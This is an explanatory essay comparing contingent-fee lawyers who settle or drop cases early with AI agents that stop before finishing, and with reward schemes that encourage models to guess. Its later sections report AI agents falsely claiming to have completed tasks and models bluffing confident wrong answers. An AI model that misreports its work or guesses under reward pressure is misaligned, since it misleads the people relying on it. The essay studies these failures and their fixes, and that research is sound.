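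This result depends on whether the plaintiff's side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and whether the client can monitor the lawyer's work. Leshem also describes models in which both sides know what a trial would bring. In those models, a client who pays the usual flat percentage does better by keeping control of the settlement, because the defendant can take advantage of the lawyer's reluctance to go to trial.

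### When malpractice lawyers drop cases

A lawyer can also stop by dropping the case, which leaves the client with nothing. Watanabe (2007), in *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem*, used this to estimate how much malpractice lawyers put their own interests ahead of their clients'. The data covered 5,379 claims against Florida doctors over death or permanent major injury. Plaintiffs dropped about 29% of the claims and settled 62%, and courts decided the other 9%.

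Watanabe's model scores lawyers from 0, for those who care only about the client's payment and ignore the cost of the work, to 1, for those who care only about their fee minus their costs. A lawyer at 0 would never drop a case, because even a tiny chance of payment is worth pursuing if the cost is ignored, whereas a lawyer at 1 drops a case once bad news makes it unprofitable. The score is higher when lawyers drop more cases and drop them earlier, and the estimate was 0.81.

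In a simulation where the lawyer owned the whole claim, the share of cases dropped before a lawsuit fell from 11.3% to 7.4%, and the average case lasted slightly longer. By this estimate, most dropped cases would still have been dropped if the lawyer had kept all the money.

The score depends on how much the cases cost the plaintiffs' lawyers, which the data don't include. Watanabe assumed that these costs followed the same pattern as the defendants'. If they were higher, lawyers would have had good reason to drop more cases, and the model would overestimate the role of self-interest. The model also fits some of the data poorly. It predicts an average payment of about $1.2 million, several times the real figure. In the model, plaintiffs start out 96% confident of winning, while defendants put the plaintiff's chances at 3%.

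A high score wouldn't show that clients were harmed, either. Defendants won about three quarters of the cases that courts decided, so some clients whose lawyers dropped their cases would otherwise have gone to trial and lost. Watanabe's study is evidence that lawyers consider their own costs, but a sensible client who paid those costs would also drop a hopeless case.

### Percentage and hourly fees in class actions

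In a class action, one lawyer represents a large group of people with similar claims, and a judge has to approve the settlement and the fee. Some courts set the fee as a percentage of the recovery. Others use the lodestar method, which multiplies the lawyer's hours by a standard hourly rate. *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements* (Helland and Klick, 2006) compared the two methods using about 400 class actions from four federal districts.

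They predicted that lawyers who expected an hourly award would put off settling in order to build up hours, but would still avoid a trial. Even under the lodestar method, a lawyer who loses at trial gets nothing. If the fee earned so far is *S*, the trial would add *L*, and the chance of winning is *p*, a trial is worthwhile only when

*p*(*S* + *L*) > *S*.

With even odds of winning, the trial would have to add more to the lawyer's fee than the lawyer had already earned on the case. In these data, the average settled case took 896 days and the average trial lasted under 10, so a trial would rarely add that much. The most profitable time to settle is just before the trial.

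The results fit the prediction. Where courts usually awarded a percentage, settlements were more likely when the trial was still far off. Where they relied more on the lodestar method, settlements became more likely as the trial approached. The evidence is weak, though, because the main estimate was significant only at the 10% level, only about 17% of the sample had a trial date, and courts that favour one method may also differ in other ways.

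The study compares two ways of paying lawyers but does not measure the right time to settle. Helland and Klick interpret the difference as wasteful delay by lodestar lawyers, so the earlier settlements may have been better for the class. Helland and Tabarrok's finding that settlements take longer in states that limit contingent fees can be interpreted the same way. Neither comparison shows what clients would have received if their lawyers had waited.

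### Settled and litigated cases in New York

New York courts require contingent-fee lawyers to file closing statements that include what their clients recovered. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) analysed 292,689 of these statements, filed between 2004 and 2013. About 84% of the cases settled, clients abandoned 13%, and courts decided 1.3%. Nearly half of all the cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

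If lawyers were settling cheaply, litigated cases might be expected to bring in much more than settled ones. The averages were almost the same:

| Recovery | Settled cases | Litigated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $89,168 | $92,534 |
| Median | $12,000 | $0 |
| 90th percentile | $125,000 | $78,845 |

Plaintiffs won 29% of the litigated cases, and those who won received $315,187 on average. Most clients would probably prefer a settlement to a gamble that pays the same on average but has a 71% chance of paying nothing.

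This is mildly reassuring, but the litigated cases are a tiny and unusual group. A lawyer might settle a strong claim for half its value and litigate a weak one because the defendant refused to make an offer. The two averages could be equal even though the first client lost a lot of money. The records also contain no cases billed by the hour, so they can't show whether 84% is higher than it would be under a different fee.

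The New York figures do show a mistake in the argument against contingent fees. Calandrillo and colleagues cite government data in which 4% of tort cases (lawsuits over injuries and similar wrongs) went to trial, and conclude that the other 96% settled. But a case that avoids trial may have ended with no payment. Helland and colleagues discuss an older study of car insurance claims in which 4% went to trial and 32% ended with neither a trial nor a payment.

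Calandrillo and colleagues also cite research by Terry Thomason on workers' compensation in New York. Claimants with lawyers settled more often than those without and received less when they settled, but they did better when the claim went to a hearing. This evidence comes closer to measuring harm because it compares what people received. But people may be more likely to hire a lawyer when their claim is in trouble, which would lower their settlements whatever the lawyer did. Thomason acknowledged that the fees were not purely contingent.

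### Settling for money

The type of fee may affect what lawyers ask for more than how long they negotiate. *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation* (Kritzer, 1987) found no systematic difference between hourly and contingent-fee lawyers in the time they spent on settlement talks. But 77% of contingent-fee lawyers asked only for money, compared with 51% of hourly lawyers.

Kritzer discusses the example of a woman who loses her job because her used car keeps breaking down. The best settlement might be another car from the dealer with a longer warranty, but a lawyer can't take a third of a car as a fee. Part of the gap arises because contingent-fee lawyers refuse cases that are unlikely to produce money. Among lawyers who could put a dollar value on what was at stake, the gap shrank to 78% against 63%. A client who mainly wants something other than money could therefore be badly served whether the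 case settles quickly or slowly.

### Consent, reputation and professional norms

A lawyer can't legally accept a settlement that the client rejects. The American Bar Association's model rules leave the decision to the client, although some clients give it to the lawyer in the fee agreement. But clients tend to follow their lawyer's advice. Watanabe cites a survey of Florida malpractice claimants in which every client accepted when the lawyer recommended accepting, and only 4.8% did when the lawyer recommended refusing. The lawyers may have advised their clients well or taken their wishes into account. Still, if a lawyer's advice is biased, the client's right to refuse offers little protection.

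The lawyer also chooses how to describe the risks. Calandrillo and colleagues point out that a 60% chance of getting nothing sounds worse than a 40% chance of getting something, though the odds are the same. A lawyer who wants to settle can use the first description without lying.

Reputation may be a stronger restraint. Kritzer's *Contingent-Fee Lawyers and Their Clients* (1998) argues that these lawyers constantly worry about finding their next clients, and that earlier research had largely overlooked how this controls their behaviour. A disappointed client is unlikely to recommend the lawyer. Calandrillo and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because most injured people hire a lawyer only once and can't tell whether a settlement was good. If so, reputation may encourage lawyers to keep clients satisfied more than to get them the best settlement. It helps least in class actions, where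 most members never chose the lawyer.

Kritzer and colleagues add that lawyers have professional standards and feel responsible for their clients, so they may still do important work when it stops paying. Calandrillo and colleagues doubt that lawyers are more ethical than other people. Watanabe's score roughly measures the combined effect of all these restraints, since a lawyer with none of them would score 1. If the score of 0.81 for malpractice cases is right, the restraints have only a small effect there.

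### Changing the fee

Under a graduated fee, the lawyer gets a higher percentage if the case goes further. In the $6,000 example, raising the trial percentage from one third to 40% would increase the lawyer's pay for the extra 40 hours from $50 to $70 an hour. At 50% it would be $100 an hour, the same as for the first 20 hours. The client would still receive more from a trial ($6,000) than from the settlement ($4,000).

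A graduated fee can, in principle, remove the disagreement over settlement completely. Suppose the lawyer receives a share *a* of a settlement and a larger share *b* of a trial award. Lawyer and client will have the same minimum if

*b* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*/(*pA*).

For the $100,000 claim, with *a* at one third, this makes *b* one half. The lawyer's minimum rises from $15,000 to $45,000, and the client's falls from $60,000 to $45,000, because the client now keeps less of a trial award. Someone who owned the whole claim would have the same minimum. If *b* is 40% instead, the gap narrows but doesn't close, with minimums of $27,000 for the lawyer and $54,000 for the client.

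No standard percentage will suit every case, because the right one depends on the cost of the trial and the expected award. The formula also takes the cost of the trial as given, an assumption that Polinsky and Rubinfeld criticise. If the percentage rises when the case reaches a certain stage, the lawyer has a reason to delay settling until then.

Leshem describes another solution, Polinsky and Rubinfeld's proposal to reimburse part of the lawyer's costs, so that a lawyer who receives a third of the award also bears a third of the costs. In the $100,000 example, the lawyer would pay $5,000 of the $15,000 and again accept no less than $45,000. Unlike a graduated fee, this also gives the lawyer the right incentive to prepare, because the lawyer pays a third of each extra cost and receives a third of the extra recovery. But someone has to pay the other $10,000 even if the case is lost, and many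 clients choose a contingent fee because they can't. Someone also has to check the lawyer's hours, which is the weakness of the lodestar method.

Calandrillo and colleagues favour a hybrid fee that rewards both work and results while keeping lawyers affordable for people on low incomes. For class actions, Helland and Klick point to a proposal to pay an hourly rate that falls as the case goes on, which would make delay less profitable. Any fee that pays for hours brings back some of the incentive to work too long, so a hybrid would have to balance that against the problems of paying only for results.

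### How far the evidence goes

The evidence moderately supports the claim that contingent-fee lawyers settle earlier than lawyers who expect payment for their hours. The class-action study and the research on fee limits both suggest this, and the shorter hours on small cases are consistent with it. The stronger claim, that they settle earlier than is good for their clients, has much less support. Thomason's comparison comes closest to testing it but provides only weak evidence.

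Research on estate agents shows what better evidence about lawyers might look like. Estate agents earn a small percentage of the sale price, so they gain little by waiting for a higher offer. A study that Calandrillo and colleagues cite found that agents kept their own homes on the market ten days longer than their clients' homes and sold them for about 3% more. A similar study of lawyers would need cases where the lawyer owned the whole claim, or where the fee arrangement was assigned at random.

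## AI agents that stop before the work is done

Contingent-fee lawyers may settle early when further work would cost them more than it pays. Outcome rewards usually don't penalize models for extra work, but AI agents still often stop before they finish a task. In a false finish, the agent stops as though the unfinished task were complete.

### What partial credit reveals

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computer tasks, such as repairing a robotics program or reproducing a published experiment. Agents had 90 minutes per task. The grader scored several subtasks in each run from 0 to 1, and the run passed if these scores averaged at least 0.95.

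Only 50 of the 782 runs passed, but another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95. None of Kimi K2.6's runs passed, though its best scored 0.94. Under pass/fail grading, that run would get the same score as the 241 runs that scored below 0.05.

Li and colleagues classified how 660 of the failed runs ended. In 518 of them the agent was still working when time ran out, and in 124 it stopped on its own. Of those 124 runs, 14 had scored at least 0.75, and the researchers count only these as false finishes. On one task, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

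In runs that the models ended themselves, Kimi K2.7 Code had an average score of 0.51, MiniMax M3 0.42, most other models between 0.22 and 0.39, and Kimi K2.6 only 0.11. The researchers attribute these gaps to differences in how well the models judge when to stop, but a low score may also mean that the model couldn't get any further. Runs that used the full 90 minutes did no better, with model averages between 0.10 and 0.35.

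The scores also don't show what an agent believed. One that stopped at 0.11 may have given up or wrongly thought it was done.

### Claims of completion in patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) recorded what agents reported when they stopped. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an advocate helps a patient get care. In one, the patient needs a new walker, and the advocate must find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and place the order. An agent can take up to 150 actions and ends the case by calling a "finish" tool with a written summary.

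Fourteen models attempted each case three times. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 left at least one required outcome undone. The agent ended 744 of these incomplete runs (71%) by calling "finish", and only 219 reached the action limit. Nearly all of the agents that called "finish" early had started the work. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 actions per case, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the limit.

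Reviewers who didn't know the model or the grade then read the summaries. They found 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 (32%) were wrong. Claude Opus 5's claims were wrong 12% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 70%. The exact figures are uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately and others had to settle their disagreements.

Mistaken confidence can't be the whole explanation for why agents quit early. Even if all 233 false claims came from the 744 early finishes, they would account for less than a third of those finishes. Most agents that quit early did not clearly claim to be done, and many summaries mentioned both finished and unfinished work.

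Early stops made up 71% of failures in BABA-Bench and 19% in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, but Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench had a tighter limit. Li and colleagues adjusted its tasks until a strong model struggled to finish within 90 minutes, whereas most models in BABA-Bench averaged far fewer than the 150 actions allowed.

### When stopping early earns more reward

Suppose an agent has a solution with an 80% chance of being right. A final check would raise the chance to 90% but take 30 steps. If extra steps don't reduce the reward, the expected reward is 0.90 with the check and 0.80 without it, so the agent should check.

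Discounting can reverse this. A discount factor *γ* multiplies the reward by *γ* for every step before it arrives. With *γ* = 0.99, the check is worth

0.90 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so the agent earns more on average by skipping it. Steps already taken don't matter, because they reduce both values equally. In general, a check of *n* steps that raises the chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is worthwhile if

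*p*₁*γ*ⁿ > *p*₀.

At a discount factor of 0.99, this check would be worth doing only if it took 11 steps or fewer, and at 0.95 only if it took one or two. A 30-step check would be worth doing only if the factor were above about 0.996.

A fixed penalty for each step works similarly. The 30-step check gains 0.10, so a penalty above 1/300 per step makes it a bad choice. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives the general argument for a penalty *λ* on each token. If accuracy at length *L* is Acc(*L*), the best length satisfies

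dAcc/d*L* = *λ*.

Accuracy is still rising at that point, so any positive penalty makes the model stop before accuracy peaks. Danzon's rule for a lawyer's hours has the same form, with the hourly wage in place of *λ*. Charging the agent for tokens also makes it stop early. If the check costs 30 cents in tokens and the agent keeps the full value of a success, running the check is worthwhile only when a success is worth more than $3.

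With a step limit, taking more time can lower an agent's expected score even without a discount or penalty. Suppose unfinished attempts score 0 and the check has probability *q* of running past the limit. The expected score from checking is then 0.90(1 − *q*), which falls below 0.80 once *q* exceeds about 11%. An agent near its limit may do better by submitting what it has.

### Training with and without time costs

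There are few controlled comparisons of agents trained with and without time costs, and they mainly measure length and accuracy rather than false finishes.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test in *ProCredit*. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model to carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as moving one alarm and turning off the others. During training, they reran the task's acceptance tests after each turn and rewarded progress as well as final success. When they discounted the credit for each turn, attempts became shorter and the models completed fewer of the hard tasks. Training without a discount worked better at all three sizes.

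GiGPO, another method in the same study, used the same progress rewards with a discount factor of 0.95. At the largest model size, it completed 57% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75% for ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the discount, although GiGPO also assigns credit differently. Because these methods also reward progress, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting on a success-only reward.

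Discounting can help when the shortest solution is also the best. *GEM* (2025) describes a small model trained to guess a number between 1 and 50, with feedback on whether the target was higher or lower. With lower discount factors, the model made fewer guesses and moved towards the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time. According to the paper, this kind of discounting doesn't fit GRPO, so developers using GRPO have adjusted the maximum number of turns instead.

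A moderate penalty on searches can also help. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) compared three settings of a penalty on the number of searches a question-answering agent made. A weight of 0.1 gave the highest and steadiest accuracy. With no penalty, the number of searches became erratic, and a weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy.

Length penalties seem to do the most damage on hard problems. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty per reasoning step badly reduced scores on the AIME mathematics competition, while a model trained with no penalty wrote the longest solutions and stayed accurate. *DLER* (2025) found that a length penalty leaves more attempts with zero reward and biases training towards short problems that the model can already solve. GRPO already gives too little weight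 to hard problems, and penalizing time may therefore make this worse.

These results make it plausible that time penalties cause agents to stop too soon. But none of these experiments trained the commercial models in the two benchmarks, so the results don't establish that this happened to those models.

### Other reasons for stopping

An agent may stop early because it mistakenly thinks it has finished. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the visible tests cover only file formats, basic commands and a few simple examples, and most of the score comes from harder hidden tests. An agent that passes the visible tests has some reason to think it is done. This would explain why seven models stopped at nearly the same score on one task.

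*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports on 45 tasks that an agent running Kimi K3 failed in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4. The agent rarely lost track of earlier progress, but it lacked a reliable way to verify that it had finished. In three cases it found a discrepancy during its own checks, attributed it to something outside its work and stopped. The grader later failed each item the agent had dismissed. An agent like this needs to interpret its checks better, and letting it take more steps without penalty wouldn't help on its own.

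Agents may also stop because they can't see what to do next. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this by giving two models a route known to work. The share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is finding a route rather than following one.

The effect is too large to dismiss, but a complete route also works as a checklist. It would help an agent that tends to declare a task finished too soon, because the agent could see which steps remained. Giving agents only the required outcomes, without the steps, would help separate the two explanations.

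Training may contribute to early stopping by giving every kind of failure the same score. Under a success-only reward, an honest report of unfinished work earns 0, as does a false claim of completion when the verifier catches it. If the verifier sometimes accepts incomplete work, submitting it earns more on average than admitting that it is incomplete. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, training on that group does nothing to discourage quitting.

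This explanation follows from the arithmetic, but neither benchmark tests it. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that partial credit alone may not be enough. Adding an attempt's final progress to its overall score didn't consistently outperform GRPO. Crediting progress to the turn where it happened worked better, raising the smallest model's success rate from 66.3% under GRPO to 71.5%.

### Scoring different failures differently

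Developers can give some failures a lower reward than others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did this in their main training runs for two small coding agents:

| How the attempt ended | Reward |
|---|---|
| Submitted a fix that passed the tests | 1 |
| Submitted a fix that failed the tests | 0 |
| Ran out of turns, tokens or time with the bug unfixed | 0 |
| Made a malformed tool call | −1 |
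| Had a response cut off partway through | −1 |
| Submitted without the exact command required | −1 |

The researchers reason that a malformed call gives no evidence about whether the model could fix the bug, but an agent that runs out of turns has made a real attempt, and penalising it further would discourage exploration.

The extra penalty also creates a training signal where there would otherwise be none. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but only one makes a malformed call. If every attempt gets a reward of 0, every advantage is 0. If the one with the malformed call gets −1 instead, the average reward is −0.125, so that attempt has an advantage of −0.875 and the others have 0.125.

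The rule of scoring a breakdown −1 matters more if the developer also penalises length. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the number of turns, reaching 0.2 at the limit of 100. Without the rule, an attempt that breaks down after two turns would score −0.004, while one that keeps working for all 100 turns and fails would score −0.2, so training would favour breaking down early. The −1 score prevents this. The main Arctic-SWE runs had no length penalty, and the researchers say that the rule for cut-off responses therefore had little effect.

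These rules don't discourage an agent from claiming to be finished when it isn't. An agent that submits a wrong fix after 20 turns gets a reward of 0, and so does one that is still working on the bug at turn 100. To discourage premature submission, a wrong submission would have to get a lower reward than admitting that the work isn't finished, much like penalising wrong answers to questions.

### Agents that work for too long

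When extra steps carry no penalty, an agent has a reason to keep going, and on ordinary bug fixes agents often keep working after the bug is fixed. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran hidden tests on each version. In successful runs by two open models, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct fix. Agents spent most of those steps testing their work and looking through the code. Across the settings tested, in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and the run ended in failure.

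The agents couldn't see the hidden tests, so some of this checking was sensible. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked a coding agent, as soon as one of its own tests passed, whether it would submit its fix. It chose to submit in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, the fix was already correct 61% to 72% of the time, so about a third of those fixes still needed work.

Persisting is more wasteful when the attempt can't succeed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Stop* that coding agents kept trying after the environment had made the task impossible, even though evidence of this usually appeared within a few steps. Giving them a tool to request outside help cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Many agents had apparently kept going because they had no suitable way to hand the problem over.

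*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate monitor to end runs that look likely to fail. The monitor averages the predictions of five small language models trained on completed runs labelled with their final results. Every three steps, starting at step 5, it estimates the risk of failure from the last three actions and their results, and stops the run if the risk is too high. The researchers tested it by replaying finished runs from two bug-fixing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

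| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 303 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 326 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 104 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

In the third row, the monitor stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 that would have failed, so the result is less impressive than the saving suggests. Total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%. Each solved task therefore cost less, but someone who needed a particular bug fixed might not welcome that trade. The researchers had set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs, but they did so using other tasks, and it worked poorly on these.

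A monitor lowers the cost per solved task only if

*g* > *m* + *r*,

where *g* is the fraction of running costs it avoids, *m* is its own cost as a fraction of the original running costs and *r* is the fraction of successful runs it stops. Claude Opus 5 caught 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on SWE-bench Verified, where StopLoss caught none. But it avoided only 16% of the running costs and added 45% in monitoring costs, so each solved task cost 35% more.

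Predicting the result early can also reduce the computation needed for training. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped each training attempt at 40 steps and had a language model score it against a list of criteria for that task. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% after training on full attempts scored by the usual tests, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. That figure excludes the computation used to produce the criteria, which came from earlier attempts that had run to completion.

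When two attempts had different test results, the early scores ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time. However, the early scores could also distinguish between attempts with the same test result. Ordinary training discarded 34.3% of groups because every attempt had the same result, while training with the early scores discarded only 9.9%. But an agent trained only on the first 40 steps gets no feedback on how to finish a longer task or when to stop.

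## Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

A language model that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess a date or abstain by saying it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the reward, and abstaining has none. The person asking would probably rather hear "I don't know" than a date that is almost certainly wrong, but a success-only reward gives both responses 0. Scoring wrong answers below abstentions removes the incentive to guess. Researchers disagree about whether to do this while a model is still learning or to leave abstention until afterwards.

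### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*λ*. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*).

This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if

*p* > *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*λ*) | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
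| 100 | 99% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing makes sense whenever there is any chance of being right. A developer can set the same thresholds by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above *t*. An abstention reward of 0.75 therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* gave 0.5 for "I don't know", which is equivalent to a penalty of 1.

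The formula describes a model that estimates its chance of being right and tries to maximise reward, but training can produce the same behaviour in a model that does neither. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at a question, of which two are right, three are wrong and three abstain. With no penalty for wrong answers, the average reward is 0.25. Right answers have an advantage of 0.75, while wrong answers and abstentions both have −0.25, so training discourages them equally. With a penalty of 1, the average drops to −0.125, and the advantages become 1.125 for a right answer, 0.125 for an abstention and −0.875 for a wrong answer. Training now encourages abstention because fewer than half of the answers given were right.

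### The comparison with exams

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess on a test because a blank answer earns no points. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three tries.

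According to the paper, hallucinations start before any reward is involved, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little to go on if a date appears only once in that text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers want good benchmark results, and most benchmarks count only right answers. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty.

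A version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examines ten influential benchmarks and finds only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gives very little. It also reports how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
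| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions, compared with −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When told in the question that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. o4-mini's original lead in accuracy therefore seems to have come from guessing rather than knowledge.

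The same study tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a company competing on accuracy would have reason to leave the safeguard out. The study recommends stating the scoring rule in each question so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty for wrong answers that the study tested, including zero.

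One reply is that benchmark scores affect a model only if developers use them to choose data, rewards or a final version. Developers probably do, but the SimpleQA results show only that scoring by accuracy favours guessing, not that the pursuit of accuracy made o4-mini guess. Human ratings are another possible cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to bluff regardless of what benchmarks reward.

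The incentive to guess also can't be overwhelming. The *Nature* version acknowledges that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since early models, even though accuracy dominated the leaderboards during that period. It also concedes that a test that states a penalty is unlike ordinary use, because users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. It adds that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

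### Stating a penalty and training with one

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether telling models about a penalty for wrong answers stops them from guessing. It gave 11 leading models questions in grade-school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, allowed them to abstain, and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while a model that never answers scores 0.

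The four models in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the stated stakes rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies tested different models on different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Both found that models answered when their chances of being right were too low to justify it.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override a habit learned over thousands of training steps. Their test of released models doesn't isolate training as the cause, but their training experiments come much closer. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for a wrong answer. They used it to train copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The copies differed almost only in the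 penalty *λ*.

With no penalty, the model hardly ever abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. The copy with a penalty of 10 at one stage abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, then went back to answering most of them while still abstaining on nearly all the harder ones. This suggests that the model was learning which puzzles it could solve, since a model that had only learned to say "I don't know" would probably have kept abstaining.

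A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a similar trade-off on competition mathematics. The table's last two columns show each copy's score, in points per 100 problems, under penalties of 1 and 10.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

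The penalty of 1 removed five wrong answers per 100 problems and lost one right answer. When the penalty rose from 1 to 10, the more cautious copy gave about 28 fewer answers per 100 problems, and roughly 88% of those would have been right. That is just under the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10, so the extra caution is about what the formula recommends, though it would frustrate a student who only wanted help with homework.

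Training a separate model for each level of risk is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with the penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. The researchers also tried passing each problem from the most cautious copy to the least cautious until one answered. This gave 90% accuracy with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, while a majority vote among 16 answers from the copy trained with no penalty gave 91%.

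On the puzzles, the copy trained with the highest penalty, 20, ended up abstaining on everything, which scores 0. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, so training at 20 missed a better policy.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Mohamadi and colleagues compare their method with one from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which adds a reward for calibration. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The method uses a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the reward is 1 for a right answer minus the Brier score, its average is

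*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 20%, reporting 20% earns 0.04 on average, while reporting 90% earns −0.45.

Under this reward, guessing still helps the model's score, but only if the model reports low confidence in the guess. Whoever uses the model then decides which answers to show. Someone for whom an error is three times as bad as a right answer is good can hide every answer with stated confidence below 75%, and someone else can choose another cutoff without retraining. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on mathematics problems, thresholding stated confidence worked as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty and worse when they did, especially when the penalty was high. They built the confidence model for this comparison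 themselves, so the result is better evidence about the general approach than about Damani and colleagues' own models.

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model is useful. As the *Nature* version notes, a model that is always wrong is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 0% confidence to all its answers. Every answer would mislead a reader who ignored the stated confidence.

### Penalties that stop a model from learning

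Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, argue that penalising wrong answers during training can stop a model from becoming good enough to answer. They study models with a hard limit on tokens, where an attempt can end in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. The model can avoid answering by reasoning until the tokens run out.

Suppose a group of eight attempts at a hard problem contains six wrong answers and two attempts that ran out of tokens. With rewards of 1 and 0, every attempt gets 0 and the group has no effect on the model. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the average reward is −0.75. The wrong answers then have an advantage of −0.25 and the unfinished attempts 0.75, so training strongly reinforces running out of tokens. The model can learn only to avoid finishing, because no attempt in the group shows it how to solve the problem.

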